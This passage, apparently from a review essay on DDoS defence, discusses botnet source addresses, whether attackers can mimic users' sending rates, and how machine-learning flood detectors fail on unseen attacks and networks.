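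*SweepSketch* (2026) tests a detector for this kind of attack on floods that last half a second. With 512 kilobytes of memory, it found all 55 attacked blocks of addresses among 20,000 active ones. In about eight hours of ordinary traffic, it raised ten false alarms, or 1.24 an hour. All ten were for the test network's own local addresses, where bursts of legitimate traffic looked like floods. That rate might be tolerable if an alarm only led to a closer look, but not if it cut off the whole block.

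### Real and false source addresses

Wu and colleagues assume that bots don't change their source address with every packet. Recent evidence makes this assumption more reasonable than it was for earlier attacks. Labovitz contrasts older attacks, which mostly used false addresses or amplification, with the large floods of 2025, which came from the real addresses of many hijacked devices. In Netscout's data, direct-path attacks were 64.4% of the total in the first half of 2026, and their share had grown for three half-years in a row. (Direct-path attacks can still use false addresses, so this isn't a measure of honest ones.)

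For the same period, Cloudflare reported a shift from botnet floods towards reflection and amplification, which seems to contradict Netscout. Part of the disagreement comes from how Cloudflare groups attacks on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DNS-based attacks made up 34.3% of its network-layer total, but this includes floods that botnets send straight to DNS servers. In the third quarter, DNS amplification alone was only 3.4%, even after growing by 215%.

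Some attackers still use false source addresses. *Distributed Pulse-Wave Simulator for DDoS Dataset Generation* attributes this to the uneven use of source address validation, in which a network refuses to forward packets with false source addresses. Academic researchers who use network telescopes, such as Degen and colleagues, are well placed to see attacks with random false addresses, but the telescopes don't detect floods from real addresses. The researchers' counts therefore cover partly different attacks from the operators' counts.

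In real networks, shared addresses also cause problems for a firewall that treats each address as one sender. Many newer bots are phones, television boxes and other home devices, and some connect through equipment that gives many customers the same public address. The firewall would then add a bot's traffic to that of innocent customers at the same address. The combined traffic might look like one suspiciously fast sender, and blocking it would cut off everyone who shares the address.

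### Can attackers afford to look like users?

The mimicry calculation depends on how many bots an attacker can get. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, estimates that the Aisuru botnet has one to four million infected machines. Labovitz estimates that older kinds of botnet had about one million active bots at their peak. He also estimates that 100 to 200 million devices are now open to exploitation, though this doesn't mean that any attacker controls them all.

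The next table shows how many flows would make up attacks of different sizes if each flow sent at a user's rate, for three such rates. Each user in the model sends 60 Mbps. The other two rates are invented, though 50 kbps might be more realistic for someone reading web pages, who sends short requests and receives much more data.

| Total attack | Bots needed at 60 Mbps each | At 1 Mbps each | At 50 kbps each |
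|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Mbps | about 8 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5 Gbps, the worked example | about 83 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 Tbps | about 17,000 | 1 million | 20 million |
| 31.4 Tbps | about 523,000 | 31.4 million | 628 million |

Almost all the attacks that Cloudflare stopped in the first half of 2026 were smaller than 500 Mbps. An attacker could send 500 Mbps using 1% of even a one-million-machine botnet, with each machine sending at the rate of a person reading a website. Attackers can therefore copy users' rates in most attacks. They can't do so in the largest attacks on websites whose visitors send little, because that would take 628 million machines, several times the whole pool.

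Attackers can now also choose between a few fast bots and many slow ones, a choice they barely had when bots uploaded 1 Mbps. Labovitz reports that the average bandwidth of botnet machines in North America rose from 275 to 482 Mbps in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Eleven such machines could produce the worked example's 5,000 Mbps if each could send at 482 Mbps.

But the way attackers pay weakens the trade-off. Pogorelec describes attack services that offer subscriptions, free trials and control panels with ready-made settings. A subscriber may pay nothing extra for using more bots within the plan's limits. In Wu and colleagues' payoff, that would reduce the cost of an additional bot to zero, and the attacker would have no financial reason not to imitate users.

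Even so, many attackers don't seem to try to match users' rates. General UDP floods, which send packets without first setting up a connection, made up 31% of the network-layer attacks Cloudflare reported in the third quarter. A site that doesn't use UDP can have all of that traffic dropped upstream, whatever the rate of each flow. An attacker whose floods usually aren't filtered gains little by disguising them. A defender should assume that an attacker can match users' rates if a rate-based firewall makes it worthwhile, but shouldn't expect most attacks to do so already.

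NETSCOUT adds that networks of residential proxies, which relay other people's traffic through home connections, now supply attack traffic from addresses that look like ordinary subscribers'. Because the machines already have these addresses, the attacker doesn't have to slow the flood down to disguise it.

### Detectors outside their training data

If sending rate no longer distinguishes bots from users, the defender needs other evidence, and many published detectors appear to tell the two apart almost perfectly. For example, *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* reports that its baseline detectors had a recall above 0.99 on ordinary test data, meaning they caught more than 99% of the attack traffic.

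Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, argues that common testing methods inflate such results. One attack can produce thousands of very similar flows, so dividing the flows at random puts near-copies in both the training and test data. Campos instead keeps all flows from an attack together and tests a detector only on attacks it hasn't seen. Where the data doesn't identify separate attacks, Campos groups flows by day as an approximation.

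Detectors have even more trouble when moved to a different network. When Campos trained detectors on a dataset from 2017 and tested them on a closely related one from 2018, recall was only 0.24 to 0.68. These datasets cover many kinds of intrusion, so the figures don't apply directly to floods. The next table applies them to the worked example as a rough guide to what such a loss could mean, assuming the 6% false-alarm rate from the 2021 system and a firewall that blocks every flagged flow.

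| Share of bots caught | Users' delivered traffic (Mbps) |
|---|---|
| No detector | 387 |
| 24% | 458 |
| 68% | 827 |
| 99% | 1,128 |

Even the worst of these detectors helps on a full link, if its false-alarm rate doesn't rise as well. But it wouldn't deter attacks in the hand-solved Bayesian game, where the catch rate has to exceed two thirds. A detector with a 68% catch rate would only just deter them.

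Other tests also found that classifiers do worse on unfamiliar networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews a study in which four classifiers were nearly perfect on their original dataset and no better than chance on related ones. In another study, of industrial networks, F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by up to 30 percentage points.

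Floods may be easier to recognise than other attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested whether detectors still caught it. DDoS was the only family that every detector caught, probably because ordinary denial-of-service floods, which have similar traffic volumes, remained in the training data. With those floods removed instead, the neural networks caught only 4% of them, although detectors based on decision trees still worked.

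Results for other attacks depended heavily on chance. One detector caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four, so an operator who tested only the successful run would have badly overestimated the detector.

A detector that recognises new floods by their resemblance to old ones may fail when an attacker deliberately changes the traffic. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* altered the five or nine traffic features that best separated attacks from normal traffic, and performance dropped sharply. A real attacker might not be able to alter all of these features without weakening the flood, but an adaptive attacker would look for changes of this kind, and a test on fixed recordings can't include them.

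*Tanchun* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence on web floods. Its test combines 317,010 real flows from a university's web servers with five real attacks recorded by a DDoS-protection company. On average, the detector's F1 score was 22.3% better than those of the methods compared. The researchers also trained it on one attack and tested it on the other four, and concluded that it remains reliable on real attacks.

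The users and attackers in that test came from different places, so a detector could do well partly by learning to tell the university's network from the protection company's. Comparing its score with those in other papers wouldn't show whether it had done so because, as *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* points out, researchers divide and prepare even the same data differently. A better test would record users and attackers at the same server and let the attackers change the flood once they had learned what the detector blocks.
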